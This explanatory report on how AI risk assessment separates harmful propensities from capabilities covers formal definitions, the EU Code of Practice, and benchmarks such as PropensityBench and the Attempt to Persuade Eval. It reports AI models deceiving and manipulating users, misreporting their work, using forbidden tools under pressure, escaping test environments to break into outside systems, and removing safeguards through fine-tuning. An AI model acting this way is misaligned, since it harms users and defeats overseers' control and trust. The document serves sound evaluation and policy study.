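# Harmful propensities of AI models as distinct from dangerous capabilities

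## What a harmful propensity is and how it differs from a capability

People who assess the risks of AI models distinguish capabilities from propensities. A *capability* is what a model can do when given a task and suitable help. A *propensity* is how likely the model is to behave in a certain way, given the situation and the incentives in it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides scoring guides for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, extraversion and altruism. Most of the 28 are harmless in most settings. Harmful propensities are tendencies towards behaviour that hurts people or weakens their control over the system, such as deceiving or manipulating users.

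If a model can talk a fair share of people in a test out of a sound belief, it has a capability for persuasion. Whether it would ever manipulate someone who came for help with a tax form is a question of propensity. Its opportunity to do so also depends on its *affordances*, meaning what its surroundings let it do through the tools, access and autonomy it has. For example, a model that sorts invoices overnight talks to nobody, so it has no chance to manipulate anyone.

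In a hypothetical example, a company uses the model in a million conversations, and the model attempts to manipulate the user in 1 of every 10,000, or 100 in total. If 20% of attempts succeed, 20 people are manipulated. Halving the rate of attempts, the success rate or the number of conversations would reduce that number to 10. Persuasive skill is hard to remove from a model that is meant to explain things well, so the other two factors matter a good deal in practice.

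The sum is too simple in several ways. It treats the success rate as fixed however often the model tries, and experiments give reason to doubt that. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, most of whom talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers counted how often the model's replies contained any of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and separately recorded whether people changed their beliefs or actions. On public policy topics, cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers told the model to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a covert goal. The model had a covert goal in both cases, so 8.8% is not an estimate for everyday use. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how often people changed their minds or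 acted.

A model's skill can also affect how often it attempts harmful behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit the feedback that trains them, by finding unwanted behaviours that the feedback rewards by mistake. In one experiment it describes, feedback from human evaluators made models better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Such training could plausibly increase both a model's ability to convince evaluators of wrong answers and its tendency to try.

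Misuse depends on a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. The bad intention comes from a human, but the model still has to comply, and readiness to comply with harmful requests is itself a propensity. Suppose that in 1,000 of the million conversations, the user asks for help manipulating somebody else. A model that complies with one in ten of these requests adds another 100 attempts, as many as it made unprompted.

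### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction between capability and propensity entered AI safety testing largely through *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which proposed both dangerous-capability evaluations and "alignment evaluations" of whether a model has the propensity to use its capabilities harmfully. The first treated deception as a set of skills: building believable falsehoods, predicting the effect of a lie, and keeping track of what to withhold. The second covered behaviours such as resisting shutdown, as well as whether a model holds out against malicious users, so misuse was relevant to both. The paper's rule of thumb gave priority to capability, with developers treating a model as highly dangerous if its skills would be enough for extreme harm *assuming* misuse or misalignment, and then demanding very strong assurance about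 its behaviour before deploying it.

In November 2023, *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, defined a propensity as a system's tendency to express one behaviour over another. GPT-3.5, for example, usually refused to write harmful content, but users could "jailbreak" it, that is, get round its safeguards with a crafted prompt, which showed that it was able to. The paper also introduced affordances, meaning what a model's surroundings allow it to do, and used them to divide capabilities. A model without internet access may have the absolute capability to browse the web but lack the contextual capability, which covers only what it can do right now. A *reachable* capability is one the model can get to from its current situation: a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers can do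 so if it can open a web page with a calculator. For auditors, this meant that a decision to widen a model's access deserves its own audit, even when the model has not changed.

The models both papers discuss are long out of date, but the scheme is still used. Bengio and colleagues apply nearly the same three parts to loss of control, their term for AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control. Loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a "harmful propensity" to use them in ways that bring it about, and a deployment environment that gives the system the access and opportunity to do so.

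### Capabilities and propensities as dispositions

The calculation has another weakness, which leads to the most careful definition available. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an average over every kind of conversation. The model might spread its 100 attempts evenly, or it might make all of them in 1,000 conversations where it earns a commission on a sale, at a rate of 1 in 10. The total is the same either way, but the difference would matter a great deal to a company about to install the model in a chain of shops.

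*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann et al., 2026) builds this dependence on the situation into the definition. It treats both capabilities and propensities as *dispositions*, which are properties defined by what something would do under given conditions. Its standard example is a fragile wine glass. Fragility isn't directly visible in the way an apple's redness is. The glass is fragile because it would probably break if something struck it hard enough, and it remains fragile even if it sits in a cupboard for fifty years.

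They write a disposition as a conditional probability:

p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour, π is the properties of the context, and θ is the properties of the system that interact with that context. For the glass, v is breaking, π is the force of the blow, and θ is the properties of the glass that let it break. To measure the disposition, an experimenter holds the system fixed, varies π, and records how the probability of v changes. The result is a curve, or a surface if several properties of the context vary at once. In the shop example, the probability of a manipulation attempt is 0.1 with a commission at stake and zero without one. These two probabilities are far more informative than the average because they show the effect of the commission.

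The same formula applies to capabilities and propensities, but different parts of the context change the probability. Capabilities vary with the *demands* of a task. A model's success at arithmetic, for example, may fall as the numbers get longer or the problem takes more steps. Propensities vary with *incentives*, a term Voudouris and colleagues use broadly. Examples include a moral justification for the request, a user who seems vulnerable, and signs that someone is monitoring the exchange. These change how likely the model is to write a harmful answer, without making the answer harder to write.

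The same paper takes three requirements from the philosophy of dispositions. The first is a causal basis. Something about the system and something about the context must together cause the behaviour, so a statistical regularity alone is not enough. One can still measure a model's disposition without understanding its internal workings, just as one can establish that force breaks glass by hitting glasses, without knowing why glass shatters. The second is gradedness. A model can be more or less prone to deceive, as a glass can be more or less fragile, so "is this model deceptive?" is a poorly formed question unless it specifies how much and under what conditions. The third is comparability. It must make sense to rank two systems on a disposition even if nobody has tested them in identical contexts.

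Comparability is the hardest requirement to meet. Two laboratories can compare how fragile their glasses are because they share a unit of force, but there is no accepted unit of social pressure or temptation. Voudouris and colleagues also concede that no mature theory identifies the cues that bring out deception in a language model, so their account mostly describes what a measurement would require. For the same reasons, they deny that red-teaming, in which testers hunt for prompts that provoke bad behaviour, measures a propensity.

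A tester has to decide whether a claim about a propensity concerns the bare model or the whole product. A model behind a content filter may keep a tendency that users never see, just as a fragile glass in a padded box is still fragile, though the glass and box together may survive a fall.

Demands and incentives can be hard to separate in practice. If a model is told that a monitor reads every message, deceiving the user becomes harder to do undetected and probably less rewarding, so one sentence of context changes both. Voudouris and colleagues treat the two families as conceptually independent, which can be true even when a real situation mixes them. They also allow that the context might be divided in other ways, such as by time to deliberate or the tools available. (They count affordances as part of π.) Propensities are also easy to mislabel. Voudouris and colleagues introduce their own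 illustration as a propensity for honesty under pressure, but the behaviour they propose to count is whether the model gives disallowed advice, which sounds more like compliance.

### Rival definitions

*Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a working paper from 2024, defines propensities as relative priorities between kinds of behaviour. A tester sorts possible behaviours into groups, such as honest and dishonest answers, and checks which group the model favours. The sorting must use at least one feature other than success at the task, or the test is a capability test. A supposed tendency can still depend on skill. Truthfulness depends on it heavily, because a model must know the truth to tell it, whereas honesty only requires the model to report what it believes. *Evaluated Properties*, part of an online AI safety textbook, notes that a new model whose answers are true more often may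 be more honest than its predecessor, or may just know more.

A more mathematical version comes from Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, for whom propensities are systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour. They start from a standard formula in educational testing, where the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With propensities it can, so they multiply two such curves:

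P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the model's position on a scale such as risk aversion, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. The resulting curve is hill-shaped. One test item offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15. A model fails if it is reckless and chooses the chance of $500, or if it is overcautious and takes the $10. If u goes to infinity, the second curve drops out and the formula becomes the ordinary capability formula again.

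The hill usefully corrects the idea that a propensity is good or bad in itself, since a model that refuses everything is useless. But the definition scores tendencies by their effect on task success, which is an awkward way to assess harmful behaviour. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues observe that a model with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. Their scale counts that as a failure, so any judgement that manipulation is harmful has to come from outside the scale.

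A looser proposal treats propensities as habits and drops talk of a model's values. A model that answers an ethics question well may just have learned what good answers look like, so its answer is weak evidence of how it will act forty steps into a purchasing task. The test suite PropensityBench instead defines a propensity as the likelihood that a model would take a harmful action if it were given the power to do so. This lets testers study dangers that a model is not yet skilled enough to pose.

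Bengio and colleagues emphasize "harmful propensity" but don't define it in their glossary. They define capabilities as the tasks or functions a system can perform and how competently it performs them in specific conditions. They define misalignment as an AI system's "propensity" to use its skills in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Readers therefore have to take "propensity" in its everyday sense to understand misalignment, a central term of the report.

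In practice, most of these definitions lead testers to collect the same evidence, counts of behaviour across situations. The definitions differ on situations that nobody has tested. On the dispositional account, a well-made curve of behaviour across situations should extend to untested ones, much as engineers estimate the strength of a beam without breaking it. If propensities are only a bundle of narrow habits, such a curve may not exist.

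### Behaviour without motives

A model can have a propensity without wanting anything. The formula p(v | π, θ) has no term for desire, and a glass can be fragile without any wish to break. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* explicitly uses "priorities" to mean priorities in action, not in motivation. For example, a model might flatter its users because the people who rated its answers during training liked agreement. That model has a propensity to flatter with no plan behind it, and its users get the same bad advice as they would if it had one.

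An "incentive" need only be a feature of the situation that makes a behaviour more or less frequent without making it easier or harder. Motives may still matter for prediction. A model that deceives in pursuit of a goal would presumably deceive again wherever that goal is at stake, while a phrase copied from training text might appear in fewer situations. But this is a hypothesis about θ that a tester can investigate without first assuming it.

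Defining a behaviour can reintroduce the problem of intent. *Evaluated Properties* describes deception as *intentionally* producing misleading output, and Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as *deliberately* getting round a person's capacity to reason, but nobody can observe intent in a transcript. Akbulut and colleagues therefore count their eight cues, using a second language model to flag them after checking its judgements against human ones. The count requires no assumption about what the model intended, though it will miss any manipulation that uses none of the eight cues.

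## How the EU Code of Practice and AI developers use the category

European regulation now distinguishes between the capabilities and propensities of AI models. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its Article 55 obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are, roughly, large-scale harms that can spread through the many products built on one model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives the detailed rules. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

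The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. Developers may also show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. According to the safety chapter's stated objectives, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

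### The ten propensities

In Appendix 1.3, Samwald and colleagues list potential "systemic risk sources", meaning factors that might give rise to a systemic risk alone or in combination. Fourteen are capabilities. They include offensive hacking, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, long-term planning, autonomous operation, evading human oversight, self-replication, automating AI research and controlling physical systems. Ten are propensities:

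1. misalignment with human intent
2. misalignment with human values
3. a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, such as to manipulate or deceive
4. a tendency to "hallucinate" (present invented facts as true), produce misinformation or obscure sources
5. discriminatory bias
6. unreliable performance
7. lawlessness, meaning action without reasonable regard to legal duties or to people's legally protected interests
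8. "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to having its goals changed, or power-seeking
9. collusion with other AI systems
10. poor coordination or conflict with other AI systems

Another 13 entries cover affordances and other circumstances, such as access to tools, the level of human oversight, the number of users and how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards. The drafters describe all these lists as non-exhaustive.

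Manipulation and deception appear under both capabilities and propensities. The capability is "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive", and the propensity is a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways", with manipulation and deception as examples. Leaving persuasion out of those examples seems right, because persuasion can be harmless, as when a model persuades a smoker to quit.

The glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. This avoids the difficulty of proving intent, but taken literally it also covers a model that repeatedly gives voters the wrong election date by mistake, which most people would call a hallucination.

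It is debatable whether hallucination belongs on a list of propensities. For Voudouris and colleagues, capabilities vary with the demands of a task, and a model is presumably more likely to invent the population of an obscure village than that of Paris, which seems to reflect a gap in knowledge. But a model that doesn't know the answer can either guess or admit ignorance, and two models with the same knowledge may differ in how often they guess. This tendency to guess is a propensity, and it probably responds to incentives, such as an instruction that wrong answers will be penalized more heavily than blanks.

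Unreliable performance fits the category less well. If a model gets the same sum right 19 times out of 20, it probably isn't quite good enough at sums. Underperforming on purpose during a test would be different, but the glossary counts that as deception. Unreliability can also increase or reduce risk, since it makes a model more dangerous in a hospital but less useful to a terrorist. Samwald and colleagues can include it only because they define propensities loosely, as inclinations or tendencies to exhibit "some behaviours or patterns". This loose definition causes few problems when a developer lists possible dangers, but it matters more when the developer sets thresholds, because the Code treats capabilities and propensities differently there.

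### Why a propensity is not itself a systemic risk

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. An old, weak chatbot that lies to every customer therefore has an extreme propensity to deceive but poses no systemic risk under this definition. In one of the most advanced models, the same propensity is a possible *source* of systemic risk.

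This fits some of the ten propensities better than others. Weak models discriminate and hallucinate too, so a developer could argue that the resulting harm is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Others could reply that people give more capable models more responsible work, such as screening job applicants for thousands of firms, where a bias does more damage. Samwald and colleagues don't settle this, but they include risks to non-discrimination among the examples that signatories must draw on when they look for systemic risks.

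Every signatory has to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code lists several possible causes of loss of control. Misalignment, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking are also on its list of propensities, self-replication and self-improvement are on its list of capabilities, and deception is on both. It would therefore be hard to assess loss of control seriously without looking at propensities.

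By contrast, the wording on harmful manipulation concerns "enabling" the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and refers to enhanced *capabilities* for persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. This describes a person using a model to spread propaganda better than it describes a model that manipulates people unprompted. The model in the earlier example, which tries to manipulate one customer in ten when it earns a commission, would fit only if the shop's customers counted as a large population, and even then "enabling" is an odd word for what the model does. The developer could still identify this behaviour as a separate systemic risk, or treat the deception as a warning about loss of control.

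### How propensities enter the duties

Signatories must write a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how they assess and limit systemic risks. Once a model is on the market, they review the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. Measure 1.3 lists "materially changed capabilities and/or propensities" as one such reason, so a change in behaviour can trigger a review even if the model is no more capable than before. The glossary does not define "materially", so it is unclear whether a rise in deception from 1% to 2% of tasks would be enough.

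Measure 3.2 requires evaluations of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". The "and/or" gives developers some freedom over what to test, though the methods must be appropriate to the risk. After release, Measure 3.5 requires them to keep gathering information on the same four things. They must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need both because a version without safeguards shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, but is weak evidence of how the released product will behave. Removing safeguards almost necessarily changes how readily the model complies.

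Measure 4.1, on whether a risk is acceptable, gives priority to capabilities. For each of the four specified risks, Samwald and colleagues require measurable tiers defined by capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Developers may add propensities to these definitions but do not have to, so a company could write its tiers for loss of control without mentioning whether its model seeks power. The company must still consider what it has learned about propensities in its final judgement, and under Measure 4.2 it may proceed with development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable.

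There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. Capabilities mostly rise from one generation of models to the next, so it makes sense to divide them into tiers, and developers can estimate when they will reach the next tier, as the Code asks them to. A tendency to deceive, by contrast, may rise or fall with each round of training. Capability tiers also follow the cautious rule of thumb of Shevlane and colleagues. The drawback is that once a model reaches a dangerous tier, safety depends on safeguards and on the model's behaviour, and the Code doesn't require a scale for behaviour.

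Many of the safeguards in Measure 5.1 change the model's propensities. For example, developers can train the model to refuse certain requests, or filter out training data that could produce undesirable propensities, such as writing reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Other safeguards, such as limiting access to vetted users, change the model's circumstances. A developer who follows the Code will therefore tend to judge a model's danger by its capabilities and reduce that danger by changing its behaviour and restricting access.

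The glossary's definition of *model elicitation* fits propensities badly. It describes technical work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects, so that testers can measure the full range it is likely to attain. This makes sense for capabilities, because better tools and more computing time bring testers closer to what the model can do. The maximum of a propensity is far less informative, because enough pressure might get almost any model to lie about something. Appendix 3 also lists fine-tuning, or further training, as an elicitation technique, but fine-tuning a model to deceive changes the tendency the tester wanted to measure. It is more useful to read "full range" as the model's behaviour across many situations, from ordinary use to strong temptation. Appendix 3 partly supports this reading, because it also requires testers to match the context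 in which people are expected to use the model.

Appendix 2 lets developers skip some of the work, including independent external evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. This works for tests of hacking skill but not for tests of honesty, where a lower score means more danger. Another condition rules out known differences in propensities that could foreseeably and materially increase the risk. This would catch a less capable model that lies more often, provided that the developer has checked how often it lies. Appendix 2 also requires a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

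Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results can be used as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test, which is a demanding standard for tests of propensities. Developers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately underperforming.

Some of this structure came after *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), which had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, where the final chapter has ten. Its drafting principles suggested that commitments might need to differentiate between intentional and unintentional risks, "including instances of misalignment". The final version applies the same sequence of risk identification, analysis and acceptance to misuse and misalignment, and distinguishes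 them mainly in its lists of risk sources.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Signatories' frameworks therefore need capability thresholds, while propensity thresholds are optional. But propensities can still affect whether a developer releases a model. In September 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, The Wall Street Journal) reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, it was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had or hadn't done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. At times it also reached for outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

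Both are problems of propensity, because a model that can complete hard tasks alone can presumably also report what it did and ask before going further. Greater capability makes these lapses more serious, since users who hand over a whole task see less of the work and depend more on an honest report.

OpenAI said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI was applying its own standard, and it is less clear that the same results would have amounted to an unacceptable systemic risk under the Code. A model that falsely reports having tested some software harms its user, but several further steps lie between that and a loss of control. The case is good evidence that a developer will act on tests of propensities, but weak evidence that the Code would have made it do so.

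### Enforcement and the research exemption

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of yearly sales. In the first cases, tests meant to measure models' hacking ability also exposed a tendency to go beyond the limits set for them. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google later disclosed that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

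According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The questions cover external evaluation, the monitoring of use, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or be delayed to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

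The Act may not apply to these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a developer places it on the market or puts it into service, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the escapes. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Whether the exemption in Article 2(8) applies may depend heavily on whether the company was already using the model internally. Apollo Research reads the exemption as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, by Apollo researcher Pistillo (2025), sets out four readings of the Act that would bring internal use within its scope, and the objections to each. On one of these readings, a developer that makes an AI system available for its own use in the EU has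 put it into service. This bears directly on the Hugging Face case because, as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in, by OpenAI's account. If staff were already relying on that model for their work, the exemption is harder to invoke than if the model was only being tested.

Even if the exemption holds, an incident in testing can affect a developer's obligations for models already on sale. Under Measure 7.6 of the Code of Practice (Samwald et al.), signatories must update their safety report on a model when they have reason to think its justification no longer holds, such as after a serious incident involving "the model or a similar model". A similar model is one with materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. If an unreleased model escapes its test environment,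 the developer would therefore have to check whether the models it already sells have the same tendency.

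## How propensities are measured separately from capabilities

A test for a dangerous tendency needs results that don't simply reflect how skilled the model is. A model that manipulates nobody in a test may be honest, or it may just be bad at manipulation. Researchers address this in three main ways. Some make the harmful action so easy that almost any model could take it. Others count attempts at harm whether or not they succeed. A third group uses a model's answers to many questions to estimate its position on a scale, for example from reckless to overcautious.

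### Staged choices

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave AI agents a choice between two simulated tools that supposedly completed the same task. One was safe and the other was harmful, for example because it bypassed security controls to reach a log file. The instructions named the harmful tool, prohibited its use and described the damage it would do. The benchmark's 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and self-proliferation, in which a model copies itself or acquires resources without permission.

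Every correct call to the safe tool returned an error message about a fault in the underlying software, which the agent could not fix. The agent could keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. The researchers sent up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, with closer deadlines or larger financial losses, from increasingly senior staff. The agent had up to 12 turns before the first message and up to 12 after each one, so a run could last 156 turns. The run ended early if the agent called the forbidden tool.

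The *PropensityScore* is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent calls the forbidden tool at least once, averaged over the four subject areas. An agent that calls the tool at the first message counts the same as one that first calls it at the last. The 12 models tested were released in 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't describe current models.

| Model | No pressure | With pressure | With pressure and a harmless tool name |
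|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

For the last column, the researchers renamed the forbidden tool. In one scenario, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" became "enable_direct_log_access_mode". The tool's function and the warnings about it stayed the same, yet o4-mini's score nearly quadrupled, so much of its restraint evidently depended on the alarming name. When asked directly whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time, so ignorance of the rules can't explain the lapses.

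The results also support the dispositional view that a propensity is a curve rather than a single number. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look equally safe without pressure, but under pressure Gemini 2.0 Flash scores more than six times as high as Claude Sonnet 4.

The rise under pressure is hard to interpret because a full run also gives the agent many more chances to call the forbidden tool. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of calling it at each of the 13 levels (one without pressure and 12 with it), and the pressure has no effect. It would score 5% without pressure, but 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%, over a full run. GPT-4o's rise from 4.7% to 46.1% is almost exactly what repetition alone would produce. More than 90% of its forbidden calls came straight after a new message, but it could have been reacting either to the pressure or simply to another request.

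Other models don't fit this pattern. Repetition alone would have taken Gemini 2.0 Flash to only about 39%, so the pressure, or the growing string of errors, probably mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 would have reached about 38% from repetition alone but reached only 12.2%, which suggests that its lapses were concentrated in a few scenarios. A tester could separate these effects by sending some agents 12 neutral reminders instead of the threats.

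Because of the forced error, the score measures what a model does when it has no permitted way to succeed, rather than which of two working tools it prefers. Scale AI, which developed the benchmark with the University of Maryland and others, describes the choice as between a safe approach that "consistently fails" and a harmful shortcut that works. Even the 18.6% average without pressure comes from runs in which the safe tool failed. GPT-4o gave up at about half of the pressure levels, which seems the right response, but it was then sent the next message anyway.

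Both design choices can be defended, because tools do fail at work, and even one lapse in 156 turns may be too many if the harm is irreversible. But 46.9% is not an estimate of how often these models would take a harmful shortcut in ordinary use.

The test doesn't fully remove the effect of skill either. An agent had to collect the right inputs with other tools before it could call the safe tool, while the forbidden tool needed no inputs. A weak model might have used the forbidden tool partly because it was simpler.

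Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general ability and propensity are largely unrelated. They report a correlation of about 0.10 between the models' scores and their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The paper is inconsistent about the direction, describing more capable models as slightly more prone to lapse in one place and slightly safer in another. With only 12 models, a correlation this small is compatible with no relationship or with a fairly strong one in either direction.

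### Counting attempts

A tester can also measure whether a model tries to do harm, whether or not it succeeds. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) did this for persuasion in *It's the Thought that Counts*. They define an attempt as any content that apparently aims to shape somebody's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, "regardless of the attempt's success". They reason that an argument that fails on one person may work on another, and that a model can repeat it cheaply to millions.

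The Attempt to Persuade Eval covers 600 topics, from harmless facts to conspiracy theories, mass murder and torture. The researchers told one model to persuade a user of a claim, and a second model played a user who firmly disagreed. A third model judged whether each message attempted persuasion, and a fourth identified refusals. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in its first message on 59 of the 100 most harmful topics. When the researchers asked it for direct help with the same acts, it refused every time. Its safeguards evidently covered requests for help committing atrocities much better than requests to persuade others to commit them.

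The labels seem reasonably reliable for identifying attempts. The third model agreed with the majority of three human raters on 84% of messages, in a sample that deliberately included many difficult cases. When five different models labelled the same GPT-4o conversations on the most harmful topics, the attempt rate varied only between 56% and 65%. However, the test can't grade how hard a model tried, because the labelling model did little better than chance on a 100-point scale of persuasive effort and kept choosing values such as 85.

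A fine-tuning experiment provides some evidence that the attempt rate measures something other than skill. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, and its attempt rate rose from 48–91%, depending on the type of harmful topic, to 93–100%. This training mainly made the model more willing to attempt persuasion and is unlikely to have made it much more persuasive.

The test measures willingness to obey, since the researchers told every model to persuade. That matters for misuse, but a model that argues for terrorism on request might never do so unprompted. Willingness can also change quickly between generations of models. A follow-up paper, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), found that newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

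The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues come closer to measuring unprompted manipulation. When the researchers gave the model only a covert goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation, manipulative cues still appeared in 8.8% of its replies.

Akbulut and colleagues also examined which cues correlated with changes of mind. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common cues, but people who encountered them were less likely to adopt the model's position. People were more likely to adopt it when they encountered attacks on an out-group or attempts to make them doubt their surroundings. These correlations are exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. If they hold up, a total count of cues combines tactics that work with tactics that backfire, so it would describe how the model tends to behave but be a poor guide to how many people it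 will sway.

In the same study, manipulative cues were more frequent when a model played the human participant than in conversations with real people. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants interact. The Attempt to Persuade Eval uses only simulated users, so its attempt rates may also differ from those real people would encounter.

In *VirtualCrime*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models criminal roles in a text-based simulation with 40 tasks, such as a kidnapping in a restaurant or a prison riot. Carrying out an assigned crime is weak evidence of a model's own tendencies, so the researchers also measured *over-harm*, the share of runs in which a model used more force or caused more damage than its task required. For example, a theft requires no force or damage, and a robbery may involve threats but not killing. A program flagged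 over-harm by searching for keywords in the model's description of its own actions. The researchers checked the flagged turns and found that 94.3% were correct.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did more harm than necessary in 18.3% of runs, compared with 5.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same developer, although their individual actions were about equally likely to succeed (85.2% and 84.2%). Tang and colleagues present this as a reason to measure dangerous capability and dangerous propensity separately.

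Haiku and Sonnet were not equally skilled in every sense. Haiku completed 62.2% of its criminal tasks and Sonnet only 14.2%, so Haiku may have reached more situations in which violence was tempting. The comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 is more convincing. DeepSeek-R1 did worse on both individual actions and whole tasks, yet it committed over-harm about three times as often, in 23.3% of runs compared with 7.5%. Across all eight models, over-harm was essentially uncorrelated with the success of individual actions.

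### Estimating a position on a scale

All these percentages depend on the mix of situations in the test. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues try to avoid this by estimating a model's position θ on a scale from roughly −3 to 3, which ideally stays the same whatever questions the tester uses. In full, their hill-shaped formula, with lower limit l and upper limit u, is:

P(success) = σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

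Here r is half the distance between the limits, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 is the slope a, adjusted to make the curve steeper when the limits are close together. This keeps the chance of success near 50% at each limit. Dividing by σ(a′r)² raises the peak, halfway between the limits, to 1.

The earlier question offered a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 (the right answer) and a 1% chance of $500. Its limits are −3 and 1, on a scale where negative numbers mean recklessness and positive numbers mean caution. The limits are lopsided because the 1% chance of $500 is worth only $5 on average, so only a very reckless model would choose it, while a slightly overcautious model might settle for the $10.

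With a slope of 1, r is 2 and a′ is about 1.65. The results are:

- At θ = −1, halfway between the limits, the chance of success is 1.
- At θ = 1, the first curve is at about 0.999 and the second at 0.5. Their product, divided by 0.93, is about 0.54.
- At θ = 3, the second curve has fallen to about 0.036, and the chance of success is about 0.04. This model nearly always takes the $10.

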